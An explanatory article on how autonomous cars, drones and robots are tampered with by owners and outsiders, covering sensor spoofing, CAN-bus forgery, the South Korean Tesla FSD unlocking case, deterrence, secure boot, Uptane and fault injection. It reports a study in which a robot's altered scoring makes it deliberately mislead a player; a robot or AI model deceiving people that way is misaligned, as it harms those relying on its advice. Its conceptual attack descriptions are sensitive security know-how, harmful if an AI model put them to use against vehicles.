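# Tampering with autonomous vehicles and robots: how owners and outsiders corrupt their software, sensing and communication

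## How autonomous machines sense, decide and communicate, and who might tamper with them

Tampering with an autonomous vehicle or robot means changing its software, hardware, sensor input or messages so that it departs from its approved behaviour. These machines are self-driving cars, drones and ground robots that measure their surroundings, choose a movement and carry it out with little or no human help. Tampering with them differs from tampering with an office computer mainly because the harm can fall on people who have no connection with the machine. A corrupted car, for example, may brake for no reason or fail to brake, and hit someone. Those who tamper range from thieves and remote hackers to the machine's own owner, who may only want it to go faster than the maker permits.

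### From an obstacle to the brakes

When a cyclist ahead of a self-driving car drifts into its lane, several sensors register the cyclist at once. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of ways to build driving systems, describes what each sensor contributes. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, gives depth and a 3D map. Radar measures range and speed and keeps working in bad weather. Two other sensors measure the car itself. A GNSS receiver gives its position using satellite systems such as GPS and Galileo, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) records its acceleration and rotation.

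These readings are only pixels, points and echoes. Perception software, today mostly neural networks, detects objects in the data, classifies them and tracks them over time. Its output is something like "cyclist, 30 metres ahead, moving left". Localisation software works out where the car is by combining GNSS, IMU and lidar data, often comparing them with a stored map. In a tunnel, where the satellite signal drops out, it can fall back on dead reckoning, which adds the motion measured by the IMU to the last known position. Measurement errors accumulate, so this works only for a while.

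Prediction then extends the cyclist's track a few seconds into the future, planning picks a path and speed that keep the car clear of that track, and control turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. *EvoEye* (2026), a paper on monitoring driving systems, divides the work into the same stages. Each stage mostly works from the output of the one before, so if perception places the cyclist a metre too far to the right, a planner that works correctly will still base its path on the wrong position.

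*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a 2025 computer security survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, draws on 121 papers to trace how sensor errors travel along this chain. In one example, an attacker makes a lidar register a vehicle that is not there. With current sensors, it is difficult to place this ghost close enough in front of the car to cause immediate hard braking, but easier to place it at medium range. If the ghost persists and moves consistently over many frames, the tracking software starts tracking it, the prediction software extends its track into the car's path, and the planner brakes. The chain can also reduce the effect of an error. Tracking software tolerates an occasional missed detection, so hiding an object for a single frame usually achieves nothing.

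Some newer systems replace the separate stages with an end-to-end model, a single network that maps sensor data directly to a driving action or path. Zhang and colleagues excluded such systems, so their account of where errors grow or disappear applies only to the staged design.

Drones and ground robots run much the same chain as cars, but with different emphasis. A car relies on detailed maps to know which lane it is in, and it has to predict what other traffic will do. A robot usually has to reach a known goal through a space without lanes or signs, so localisation and avoiding nearby obstacles matter most. A drone also has to stay in the air. In PX4, an open-source flight control system, the innermost control loop runs about 400 times a second and relies heavily on the IMU, while the loop that follows the planned path runs at 100 to 250 times a second. A false IMU reading can therefore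 reach a drone's motors within a few milliseconds, without passing through perception or planning.

### Sensor fusion

Sensor fusion means combining several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings or of the machine's position. For localisation the usual tool is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that gives each source a weight according to its expected precision. In the simplest case two sensors report positions x₁ and x₂ with error variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the fused position is

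x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose a false satellite signal puts the car 2 metres left of its true position, and the filter assumes a typical GNSS error of 1 metre. Lidar matched against a map gives the true position, with a typical error of 0.1 metres. The filter therefore gives the lidar a hundred times as much weight as GNSS, and the fused position moves by only 2 centimetres. If fog or a featureless road raises the lidar's typical error to 2 metres, the same false signal moves the fused position by 1.6 metres. Fusion thus protects the car well only while an uncorrupted sensor dominates the estimate.

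The benefit is similar in perception, where a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard fusion as a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor. But of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in their survey, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that fuses sensors. Many published attacks may therefore fail on a real car, but for most of them nobody has shown that fusion stops them. Simply adding sensors is a weaker measure, because three lidars of the same model have the same weakness. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that redundancy helps against random faults but not against an attacker who knows and targets a particular sensor.

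### Where the software runs and what connects it

In most cars, the command to brake for the cyclist goes to an electronic control unit (ECU), one of many small computers that run functions such as braking, steering or the display. The software stored in an ECU to run its hardware is called firmware. ECUs exchange messages over shared wiring, mainly the CAN bus, which carries drivetrain and safety messages, according to *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (2026), a literature review. Every ECU on a stretch of the bus receives every message sent there. A CAN message has a label for its content but no proof of who sent it, so the receiving ECU cannot tell a genuine message from a correctly formatted fake.

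Gateways, computers that pass messages between parts of the network, can filter some of this traffic, but they help less against someone already connected to the relevant wiring. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026), a paper on redesigning in-vehicle networks, cites recent attacks on modern vehicles in which access to wiring at the edge of the car was enough to impersonate trusted ECUs and command safety-critical functions.

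*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) describes how carmakers are now moving functions out of the many ECUs into a few powerful central computers. In the paper's list of vehicle models, entertainment and connectivity mostly run on Linux or Android, while driver assistance mostly runs on specialised systems such as QNX. Linux and Android make development faster, but they also bring the many security flaws already found in them elsewhere. Little research has examined how many of those flaws an attacker could use in a car, according to Simon and colleagues.

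A car connects to the outside world in several ways. Bluetooth and Wi-Fi link it to phones and other equipment nearby. The mobile network links it to the maker's cloud, the servers that collect data from vehicles and send them over-the-air updates, which are new software delivered by radio without a workshop visit. V2X, the radio traffic between vehicles and with roadside equipment, carries messages such as hazard warnings, which senders can sign using digital certificates. Mechanics plug diagnostic tools into a socket called the OBD-II port. *CAN Disabler* (2026), which proposes a hardware block on unauthorised CAN messages, notes that the units facing outside networks, such as those for V2X, entertainment and car access, are larger than most others in the vehicle and that their software is hard to make reliable.

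### What an attacker can corrupt

An attacker can target the machine's software, sensing or communication. All three appear in the threat list of UN Regulation No. 155, the cybersecurity rules for vehicle approval from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

Tampering with software changes the code, the settings or the trained models inside the machine. The regulation's examples include fabricated updates and altered brake parameters. A common defence is secure boot, a start-up process that checks each piece of software for a valid signature before running it. Tampering with sensing corrupts the data that goes into the software but leaves the code intact, so secure boot cannot detect it. The attacker may send a false signal that the receiver accepts as real (spoofing), drown out the real one (jamming), or replace the sensor. Tampering with communication means faking, altering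 or blocking messages on the CAN bus, over V2X or from the cloud.

These categories overlap somewhat. False GNSS signals fit better under sensing, because the car uses them only to measure its position, although the UNECE lists them under communication because they arrive by radio. One kind of tampering can also enable another. For example, an intruder who has changed the software of one ECU can use it to send false messages to the others.

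### Who the attackers are

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what access and knowledge they have, and what they want. Security researchers have often used the Dolev-Yao model, in which the attacker can read, alter and send any message on the network but cannot break the encryption. In *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model*, Ponikwar and Hof (2016) argued that this model fits vehicles badly. It assumes too powerful an attacker, since hardly anyone controls every network that a vehicle uses. It also omits the possibility that an attacker with physical access to the device may extract its secret keys and from then on count as a legitimate participant.

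*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sorts attackers by how long they can access the hardware. Also sorting them by what they know and want gives four broad types.

| Attacker | Access | Knowledge | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger nearby | Minutes or hours near the machine; light, sound or radio from a distance | Published research and ready-made tools; rarely the exact sensor set-up | Theft, disruption, sometimes a crash |
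| Remote intruder | Internet, mobile network or a cloud account; no physical contact | Software flaws, stolen passwords | Money, data, control of many machines at once |
| Owner | The machine itself without time limit, valid keys and accounts, spare parts to practise on | Anything from none (buys a finished device) to expert | The same machine with different limits |
| Insider at the maker, or a state that can compel it | Update servers and signing keys | Internal design documents and source code | Sabotage, surveillance, disabling a whole fleet |

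Real attackers do not always fit in one row. A remote intruder who steals an employee's password gains part of an insider's access. A workshop has the owner's access for hours or days, and *A Formal Model to Facilitate Security Testing in Modern Automotive Systems* (2018) includes an "evil mechanic" who works on many cars. Drivers usually cannot tell what the garage changed. A state is probably the strongest attacker. Ponikwar and Hof found a nearly all-powerful attacker realistic in only one case, where a group such as a foreign power takes over roadside infrastructure and floods vehicles with false warnings. A state with legal power over the manufacturer might not need to break in, because it could make the manufacturer sign the altered software, which the car would then accept as genuine.

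### Why the owner is the unusual case

Ordinary security protects the user from other people. A bank and its customer, for example, both want the password to keep thieves out. But a machine with a speed limiter, or a drone banned from flying near airports, has to protect other road users and bystanders from its own user. The user may want the limit removed, and the people it protects neither bought the machine nor agreed to its use.

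Breier and Hou call the owner profile "easily overlooked". ISO/SAE 21434, the main engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, rates harm to road users, so an owner who attacks their own car seems to fall outside it. Breier and Hou argue that the standard still applies when the damage reaches others, as when an owner defeats a speed limiter or disables a safety monitor. Some owners do tamper with their own cars. In April 2026, South Korea's transport ministry asked police to investigate people who had switched on Tesla's driver-assistance software without authorisation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. Yet the UNECE threat list treats the owner only as someone to protect, either an "innocent victim" whom an attacker tricks into loading malware or a person with private data. The list includes falsified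 mileage and driving speed but doesn't mention that the owner is usually the one who gains from them.

The owner's access also changes how engineers rate threats. One example method in ISO/SAE 21434 adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity that an attack requires. A total of up to 13 means the attack's feasibility is rated high, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Breier and Hou give 0 points for opportunity to an owner and 10 to a stranger who must remove and refit an ECU unnoticed. An attack that scores 13 for the owner thus scores 23 for the stranger, which lowers its rating from high to low.

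Other methods in the standard do not capture this difference. The simplest considers only the route of attack and rates every physical route very low. Another multiplies four factors, E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U, where V stands for the route, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it requires and U for whether it needs a user's cooperation. For a physical route V is 0.20, so even with the most favourable values for the other factors E reaches only 0.91, below the cut-off of 1.05 for "very low". Both methods therefore rate someone who has had the car in their own garage for years as the least capable attacker. Breier and Hou looked at ten published hardware attacks on vehicle parts that succeeded through physical access, and both methods would have given every one the lowest rating. Because the ten were hand-picked successes, they do not show how often such attacks fail, but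 they do show that the need for physical access is a poor reason to dismiss a threat.

The owner does not need to be an expert either. The first person to attack a component may spend weeks or months on it, but others can repeat the attack with only the published procedure and the same equipment. Attacking one unit can also expose others. In eight of the ten cases, the attack yielded firmware or a secret common to a whole class of devices, or defeated a mechanism that other protections depend on. An owner who only wanted to change their own car may therefore help people attack other cars.

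An owner's motives matter as much as their abilities. Owners want the machine to keep working, and they usually ride in the car themselves, which restrains them somewhat. The restraint is weaker for drone owners, who stay on the ground. Ponikwar and Hof describe a driver stuck in traffic who sends out false hazard warnings to clear a lane, and who has to weigh the time gained against the chance of overlooking a real hazard. The wish to keep the machine working also makes this tampering harder to notice than theft, because a modified car drives normally nearly all the time and its owner has no reason to report anything. Many defences put the machine in a safe state, such as a controlled stop, when its inputs appear unreliable, but an owner who altered those inputs on purpose has a reason to disable that response too.

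Locking the owner out completely would not solve the problem either. Owners open their machines to repair them or to look for security flaws, and the machine cannot always distinguish this from tampering. Every lock that only the maker can open also gives more control to an insider at the maker, or to a government with power over the maker.

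## Owners who modify their own vehicles, drones and robots

Most owners who tamper with their machines want something that the maker or the law withholds. Some want a paid feature for less than its price. In 2020 the Canadian company Ingenext sold a module that made some Teslas accelerate faster, at a lower price than Tesla's own upgrade, until Tesla changed its software to detect the module. Others want to get around a limit, such as a ban on using a feature in their country or flying a drone near an airport. Some drivers want to stop their car from checking whether they are watching the road. Some truck owners remove emission controls to save on fuel and repairs. Some people alter their robot vacuum cleaners, usually for privacy, to work without the maker's cloud, which endangers nobody.

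An owner might also want a machine that favours them over other people, for instance in a crash. The evidence for this motive comes mainly from surveys and laboratory demonstrations. The evidence that owners want to use forbidden features includes a well-documented case from 2026, in which South Korean police investigated dozens of Tesla owners.

### Full Self-Driving in South Korea

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance feature. It follows a route, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla introduced it in South Korea in November 2025, at first only for the Model S, Model X and Cybertruck.

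The restriction stems from the free trade agreement between South Korea and the United States, which exempts US-built cars that meet American safety standards from Korean safety certification, according to DigitalToday. Most Model 3 and Model Y cars in the country come from Tesla's factory in China, so they need that certification, which FSD does not have. In spring 2026 only 4,292 of the 180,684 Teslas registered in South Korea, or 2.4%, could legally use FSD, according to The Investor. The excluded cars contain the same computer as the approved ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers*, so their owners lack only permission. These owners may also doubt that the ban has much to do with safety, since the US-built cars did not have to pass the Korean test.

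More cars have since become eligible. On 10 July 2026 Tesla began releasing a lighter version of FSD for US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars with an older computer, according to mt.co.kr's *With FSD unlocked, used Teslas become 'precious'* (2026). By early November about 20% of South Korea's Teslas could legally use FSD, according to Kalmowitz's *Tesla Allegedly Misled Thousands Of South Korean Customers About 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). Cars built in China remained excluded.

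On 31 March 2026 the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport warned owners that activating FSD without authorisation was illegal. Tesla Korea had reported a software vulnerability to the ministry, and owners abroad were already using unofficial devices to switch the feature on. The ministry relied on two articles of the Motor Vehicle Management Act. Under Article 29, a car with FSD activated this way does not meet the safety standards, so nobody may drive it. Article 35 forbids changing, installing, adding or deleting software without authorisation if this could affect the car's safe operation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won, about $13,600.

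Tesla also sent owners emails and in-app messages threatening to end their access to related services, according to Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Cracks Down on FSD "Jailbreaking"* (2026). It added that it could refuse warranty claims even if the device had caused no damage, and that owners would bear full responsibility for accidents.

The company also intervened remotely, but reports differ on what it switched off. In its English edition, Asia Business Daily wrote that Tesla "deactivates the vehicle remotely", which would mean that the car no longer drives. The Investor describes software updates that block unauthorised access to FSD, and Tesla threatened owners with a loss of services in its notices. Tesla therefore most likely disabled the function and left the car usable. The difference matters for safety because the power to immobilise a car remotely is far more dangerous than the power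 to withdraw a feature.

The ministry said that attempts to activate FSD fell sharply in April but did not stop. On 23 April it announced that it had asked the police to investigate. Park Yong-gap, a member of the National Assembly's transport committee, later released data showing 85 recorded cases of attempted activation up to 28 April. The fall followed the ministry's warning, Tesla's notices and the remote blocking, which all came within a few weeks, so it is hard to tell which of them worked.

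On 27 October, Seoul police announced that they had sent 80 people to prosecutors on suspicion of violating the Motor Vehicle Management Act and had seized 21 devices, according to Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 ‘FSD’ 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지…80명 무더기 송치* (2026). Some suspects had bought their devices abroad, while others had built them from open-source material. The share of offenders caught is unknown, because the earlier figure of 85 counts only attempts recorded by April, the investigation that identified the 80 suspects ran until October, and nobody knows how many owners escaped notice. Police knew of no crashes caused by the tampering, according to Schock (2026), in *Schwarzfahrer 🚗 Tesla-Fahrer knacken Full-Self-Driving-Sperre*, an AI-assisted German summary of other press reports.

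Several English-language outlets reported that police had arrested the 80 suspects, among them Kenney (2026), in *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*, and Loynds (2026), in *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod*. The Korean reports do not support this. Seoul Shinmun used the word *songchi*, which means that police transfer a case to prosecutors, with or without the suspect in custody. The mistake probably comes from the word *geomgeo*, which appears in Edaily's *테슬라 'FSD', 인증 없이 켰다…80명 무더기 '적발'* (2026). Dictionaries often translate it as "arrest", but Korean police also use it for suspects they have identified but never detained. According to Schock's summary, police transferred the 80 without arresting them.

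### What a fine can deter

An owner who buys a Chinese-built Tesla and activates FSD illegally seems to save 28 to 29 million won, which is more than the maximum fine of 20 million. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering at Daelim University, told The Investor that US-built Teslas cost roughly 20 million won more than Chinese-built ones, and that FSD costs another 8 to 9 million.

Suppose this buyer cares only about money. Tampering is then worthwhile if the gain G is larger than the expected fine, p × F, where F is the fine and p is the chance of having to pay it. The fine deters the buyer only if p is greater than G/F, which here is at least 28/20, or 140%. Because p can't exceed 100%, the fine can't deter this buyer, who would come out 8 to 9 million won ahead even if certain to pay the maximum.

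For most owners, however, this calculation exaggerates the gain. The 20 million won also pays for a different car, often a larger one, and a person who already owns a Chinese-built Model Y does not get that money back by tampering with it. This owner gains the use of FSD, and Tesla's price is a rough guide to its value. The one-off price is about 9.04 million won, and since 21 August Tesla has also offered a subscription for 150,000 won a month, according to mt.co.kr.

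| Who tampers | Gain from tampering | Chance of the maximum fine needed to cancel the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer who would otherwise pay for a US-built car with FSD | 28 to 29 million won | Over 100%, so the fine alone cannot deter |
| Owner of a Chinese-built car who values FSD at its one-off price | 9.04 million won | 45% |
| Owner of a Chinese-built car who wants FSD for one year, valued at the monthly price | 1.8 million won | 9% |

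A fine can therefore deter ordinary owners, but only if they are fairly likely to be caught. The chance of that is unknown, because nobody has counted the people who tampered. If there were 800 of them, the 80 suspects would imply a 10% chance of being caught and an expected fine of at most 2 million won, just enough to deter someone who wants FSD for a year. If there were 8,000, the chance would be 1% and the expected fine at most 200,000 won, little more than the price of one month's subscription. Privacy laws also make detection difficult by restricting the authorities' access to data from individual cars, according to The Investor. Some suspects had discussed online how to keep the car from recording their use of FSD.

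Unlike a fine, blocking the feature takes away what the owner gained by tampering. Internet Info Agency put the price of a device at around €500, or roughly 750,000 won. If Tesla detects the device and blocks FSD within a month, the owner loses money even without a fine, having paid 750,000 won for something that would cost 150,000 won by subscription. Fast detection by the maker can therefore deter more owners than a heavier penalty that is rarely imposed. This works only while the block holds, though, and industry officials told The Investor that Tesla's measures had limited effect.

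Prison and liability matter most where the fine is too small to deter owners. Two years in prison outweighs any saving on a car, but this threat also depends on detection. Liability for a crash doesn't depend on it in the same way, because the crash itself attracts investigators. The damages can also far exceed 20 million won. But owners will consider liability only if they expect to crash. They also already accept part of this risk, because Korean courts hold the driver responsible even while driving functions are engaged, as The Asia Business Daily's *Trusting Autonomous Vehicles After a Drink* explains.

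Some owners of Chinese-built cars had already paid for FSD and could not use it, so money does not explain every case. A group of owners sued Tesla for refunds of an option that had been unusable in South Korea for nine years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Government Regulation Is the Issue"...Tesla Denies Responsibility*. At a hearing in March 2026, Tesla blamed government regulation and argued that it had never promised a date. An owner in this position may see an unofficial device as a way to get what they bought, and a fine set higher than the feature's price would not address that motive.

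A legal way to get the feature might also reduce tampering. On the trading platform Carrot, completed sales of used Teslas that can run FSD rose by 221% in the four weeks after the July release, compared with 84% for all Teslas. Many buyers evidently preferred an eligible car to an illegal device. It is unknown whether fewer owners tampered as a result.

### How common owner tampering has been

Older machines give some idea of how many owners tamper when it is easy and profitable. The largest estimate is for diesel pickups in the United States. In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that owners and workshops had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 of them in about a decade, or around 15% of the diesel pickups originally certified with such controls. It expected these trucks to emit more than 570,000 tons of additional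 nitrogen oxides over their lifetimes.

The EPA based its estimate on investigations of companies that sold the necessary products, not on a random sample of trucks, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. The estimate also describes the 2010s, and enforcement in the United States has changed since then. Still, it shows that owner tampering can reach a large minority of machines once businesses sell finished products that most owners can use without understanding the software.

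By comparison, the 85 recorded cases in South Korea amount to about 0.05% of the Teslas that were ineligible in April. The pickup figure estimates all tampering over a decade, while the South Korean figure counts attempts detected over a few weeks, so the two are not directly comparable. But part of the difference is probably real, because a Tesla is in regular contact with its maker, which can notice and respond to a change, whereas most of the pickups had no such connection.

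Odometer fraud is another old form of tampering, and sellers profit from it directly. In a 2018 resolution, the European Parliament cited studies that found manipulated odometers in 5% to 12% of used cars sold within a country and 30% to 50% of those sold across borders. The higher cross-border share fits this profit motive, because buyers have more trouble checking the history of a car from another country.

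Truck tachographs are a closer parallel to driver supervision. They record driving time and speed so that inspectors can check whether drivers rest enough, and a company that falsifies the record can get more hours out of each driver. The security researcher Ross Anderson studied British offences in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998). About 70% of the offences that led to convictions involved misuse without technical tampering, such as recording one driver's hours under another's name. Around 20% involved interference with the wiring or signals that supplied the device. Convictions cover only people who were caught, so these percentages don't show how many truckers cheated. The figures suggest that people choose the easiest method, and may attack a computer's inputs if the computer itself is well protected. The European Union later required new tachographs to compare their speed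 signal with a second source of motion data.

People have tampered with drones for years, but there is no good estimate of how often they do it. After a hobby drone crashed on the grounds of the White House in January 2015, the Chinese manufacturer DJI issued an update that blocked flights over central Washington. By 2017 hobbyists were sharing ways around DJI's flight limits and some sellers offered ready-made modifications. DJI responded with further updates. The US Federal Aviation Administration receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but these reports cannot be used to estimate how common tampering is, because witnesses on the ground or in a cockpit cannot tell whether a drone has been modified. In January 2025 DJI removed most of its blocks in the United States and now shows pilots a warning that they can dismiss. Since then, American pilots have had little reason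 to remove DJI's limits, though they can still fly illegally.

Drivers also tamper with sensing by deceiving the systems that check whether they are paying attention. In *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, Lambert (2026) described videos in which owners sleep, play games or work on a laptop while the car drives.

Videos made to attract viewers cannot show how common the practice is, but surveys indicate that many drivers would like less supervision. *Habits, Attitudes, and Expectations of Regular Users of Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In it, 53% of General Motors Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.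 None of these systems could drive safely without supervision. Drivers who overestimate a system this way will tend to find its warnings a nuisance and may see little risk in defeating them.

### Machines that favour their owners

The owners described so far wanted more features, lower costs or less supervision, and any danger to other people was a side effect. A more worrying prediction is that owners will reprogram machines to put their owners' safety or interests ahead of other people's. Two well-known pieces of research address this prediction, one on whether people would want such a machine and the other on how hard it would be to make.

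*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. Participants imagined a self-driving car that must kill either several pedestrians or its own passenger. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one.

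Participants approved in general of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. In another survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 50 for the car that protects its passengers and 19 for the one that would sacrifice them. This is a social dilemma, since everyone might be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to choose a car that doesn't.

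The surveys suggest that a law requiring every self-driving car to minimise deaths might put buyers off. The median likelihood of buying one was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that regulation could delay the adoption of self-driving cars, and so lead to more deaths than it prevents if these cars avoid many ordinary accidents.

The surveys only partly support this prediction. They show a motive, because someone forced by law to use a car whose rules they dislike has a reason to change those rules. But participants rated their willingness to buy a car, not to alter one, and their answers suggest that many would not buy it. Answers about an imaginary purchase are also a weak guide to behaviour, and the dilemma assumes that the car knows for certain who will die. A real planner works with uncertain predictions and mostly tries to avoid collisions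 altogether. It may contain no clear rule about whom to sacrifice, which would leave an owner nothing simple to change. The danger is also so rare that few owners would risk prison to avoid it.

Small everyday advantages are a more likely aim, because an owner would benefit from them on every trip. A car could leave smaller gaps, push into queues or yield less often to pedestrians. At least one maker has already met demand for such behaviour. Tesla let some users of an early version of FSD choose settings that allowed the car to roll slowly through stop signs. In 2022 it recalled almost 54,000 cars to remove this function, after discussions with the US road safety regulator. The case shows that an ordinary setting can save an owner time while putting other people at risk, even without tampering. If regulators forbid such a setting, some of the people who liked it may look for an unofficial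 way to restore it.

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield examined how hard such a change would be. They worked with a type of robot with a separate program for ethical decisions. Before the robot acts, this program simulates each available action, predicts how it would affect people nearby and scores the outcome. The robot then takes the action with the best outcome for them. To make these predictions and scores, the program needs information about what a person wants and which actions would help or hurt them.

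Vanderelst and Winfield argue that a robot that predicts outcomes in order to help people can use the same predictions to exploit or harm them, and that someone only has to change how its program scores the outcomes. They demonstrated this with a guessing game in which the robot knew the right answer and could advise the player. The original robot helped the player win. After a small change to the scoring, it competed with the player for its own gain, and after another it deliberately misled the player. They concluded that building ethical robots necessarily makes it easier to build unethical ones, and that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse, so laws and oversight are also needed.

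The experiment strongly supports the claim that such a robot is easy to alter once someone can edit its program. It is weaker evidence about owners, because Vanderelst and Winfield had built the software and could change it freely, while the owner of a commercial robot usually faces encrypted files and signature checks. Researchers got past such checks in 2023, when they used physical access to a Tesla to unlock paid features, but this took expert work. The argument also applies most clearly to robots that score outcomes in a separate step. A machine controlled by one large neural network may not weigh the owner's interests against other people's in any single place, so changing that balance could require retraining.

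An owner also needs a reason to make a change, however easy it is. Owners have little use for a robot that harms people at random, and a robot that misleads people might mislead its owner too. They are more likely to give their own time, comfort or safety more weight in the score and leave the rest of the program intact. Like other owner modifications, this change would be hard to notice, and once one expert had developed it, others could buy it as a finished product, as happened with the diesel pickups.

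## How a machine checks that its software is genuine

Many modern vehicles use digital signatures to prevent altered programs from running. The maker computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes, and signs the hash with a secret private key. The machine holds the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't produce them. This key doesn't need to be secret, but the machine has to store it where nobody can change it, because an owner who replaced it with a key of their own could sign any program and the machine would accept it.

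### The chain of trust

The signature check is itself a piece of software, and someone could alter that too. Secure boot avoids this problem by starting from a program that nobody can rewrite. Medam and Bruce (2026), in *Automotive HSMs*, describe how an ECU starts up:

1. The processor runs a small program from the boot ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the chip manufacturer sets during production.
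2. This program uses a key protected by the hardware to check the signature of the bootloader, which starts the rest of the software.
3. The bootloader checks the operating system, which in turn checks the applications.
4. If a signature is invalid, the ECU does not run that piece of software.

To run an altered application, an attacker would have to alter the operating system that checks it, then the bootloader that checks the operating system, and finally the boot ROM, which no software can change.

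Many ECUs use a hardware security module (HSM) to do the checking. The HSM is an isolated part of the chip that stores the keys, and in the strongest designs it has its own processor and memory. The main processor can send it a fixed set of commands, such as a request to verify a signature, but can't read the secret keys, so an intruder who takes over the main processor can't copy them.

Makers can still weaken the system through mistakes. Medam and Bruce list signing keys shared between product lines, debugging connections left open, and updates whose accompanying data the ECU never checks. They argue that attackers succeed more often through such mistakes than by breaking the cryptography, but they base this on general experience, not a count of cases.

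A program's signature stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in the program. Suppose version 7 of a brake controller's firmware repairs a flaw in version 6. An attacker could reinstall version 6, which the maker did sign, and then use the flaw. To prevent this, the chip stores the lowest acceptable version number in a counter that can only go up. Once the counter reaches 7, the ECU rejects version 6 despite its valid signature. The maker then can't easily return to version 6 if version 7 turns out to be unreliable. The counter also doesn't stop an owner from blocking the update and continuing to run version 6.

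The car downloads an over-the-air update into a spare area of memory and checks its signature and version. It switches to the new software at the next restart, when secure boot repeats these checks in case someone has changed the contents of the memory since.

### How Uptane divides the signing keys

All of this depends on the maker keeping its private keys secret. If a single key could sign updates for a whole fleet, anyone who stole it could install any software on every car. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, divides the signing among several keys so that stealing one is not enough to do this. *zk-ScalHard* (2026), a paper on verifying vehicles before they receive updates, calls Uptane the current industry standard.

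Uptane uses two servers. The Image repository holds the software for all vehicles and signed lists of each file's size and hash. Its contents don't change often, so its most important keys can stay offline, for instance on a device in a safe. The Director repository decides which files each car should install. It has to respond to cars automatically, so most of its keys must be online, where an intruder who takes over the server can use them. Before a car installs a file, its main update computer checks that both repositories have signed the same size and hash. An intruder who controls only the Director can't get a car to install a malicious program, because the program's hash isn't in the Image repository's lists.

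This intruder could still misuse genuine files, for example by ordering a car to install an outdated version or one meant for different hardware. Uptane therefore recommends that the Image repository's lists also include a release counter and the hardware each file is meant for, so that the car can reject such orders.

Each repository also divides its signing among four roles. Uptane's *Best Practices* suggest how many keys each role should need on the Image repository:

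| Role | What its signature confirms | Keys needed to sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Which public keys are valid for every role | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The size and hash of each software file | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the lists belong together | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available | 1 of 2 |

If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each of the four Targets keys, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about 1 in 250,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. In practice the benefit is smaller, because one break-in or one corrupt employee may reach several keys at once, so Uptane recommends keeping the keys apart. Under its guidance, one key per role is enough for the Director's online keys, because an intruder who controls the server can use every key on it.

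The design is weaker for small ECUs. Because they lack the computing power for every check, Uptane allows them to check only the Director's list of files. An attacker who has the Director's keys and can send data inside the car could make such an ECU accept software that isn't genuine. Recovery from a key theft can also be slow. The Root role can cancel stolen keys and name new ones, but Uptane advises makers to update affected cars by hand, usually at a dealer, because makers can't be sure of safely updating an ECU that an attacker may already control.

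Researchers have used mathematical proofs to look for errors in such systems. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes one project that verified security properties of an Uptane client's code, which runs in the vehicle. Another project analysed update protocols against a Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the network. Such proofs can rule out whole classes of design error, but they do not cover an owner who opens the ECU or a maker that signs harmful software. Uptane also does not cover physical attacks or malware inside a properly signed package.

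### When the attacker holds the chip

At the end of a signature check, the processor compares two values and continues only if they match. Cryptography makes it practically impossible for an altered program to produce a match, but it can't guarantee that the chip carries out the comparison correctly. In a fault injection attack, an attacker physically disturbs the chip during the comparison, for example through its power supply or with a laser, so that it skips an instruction or computes a wrong result. The chip may then run the altered program even though the signature is invalid, and the attacker doesn't need the private key.

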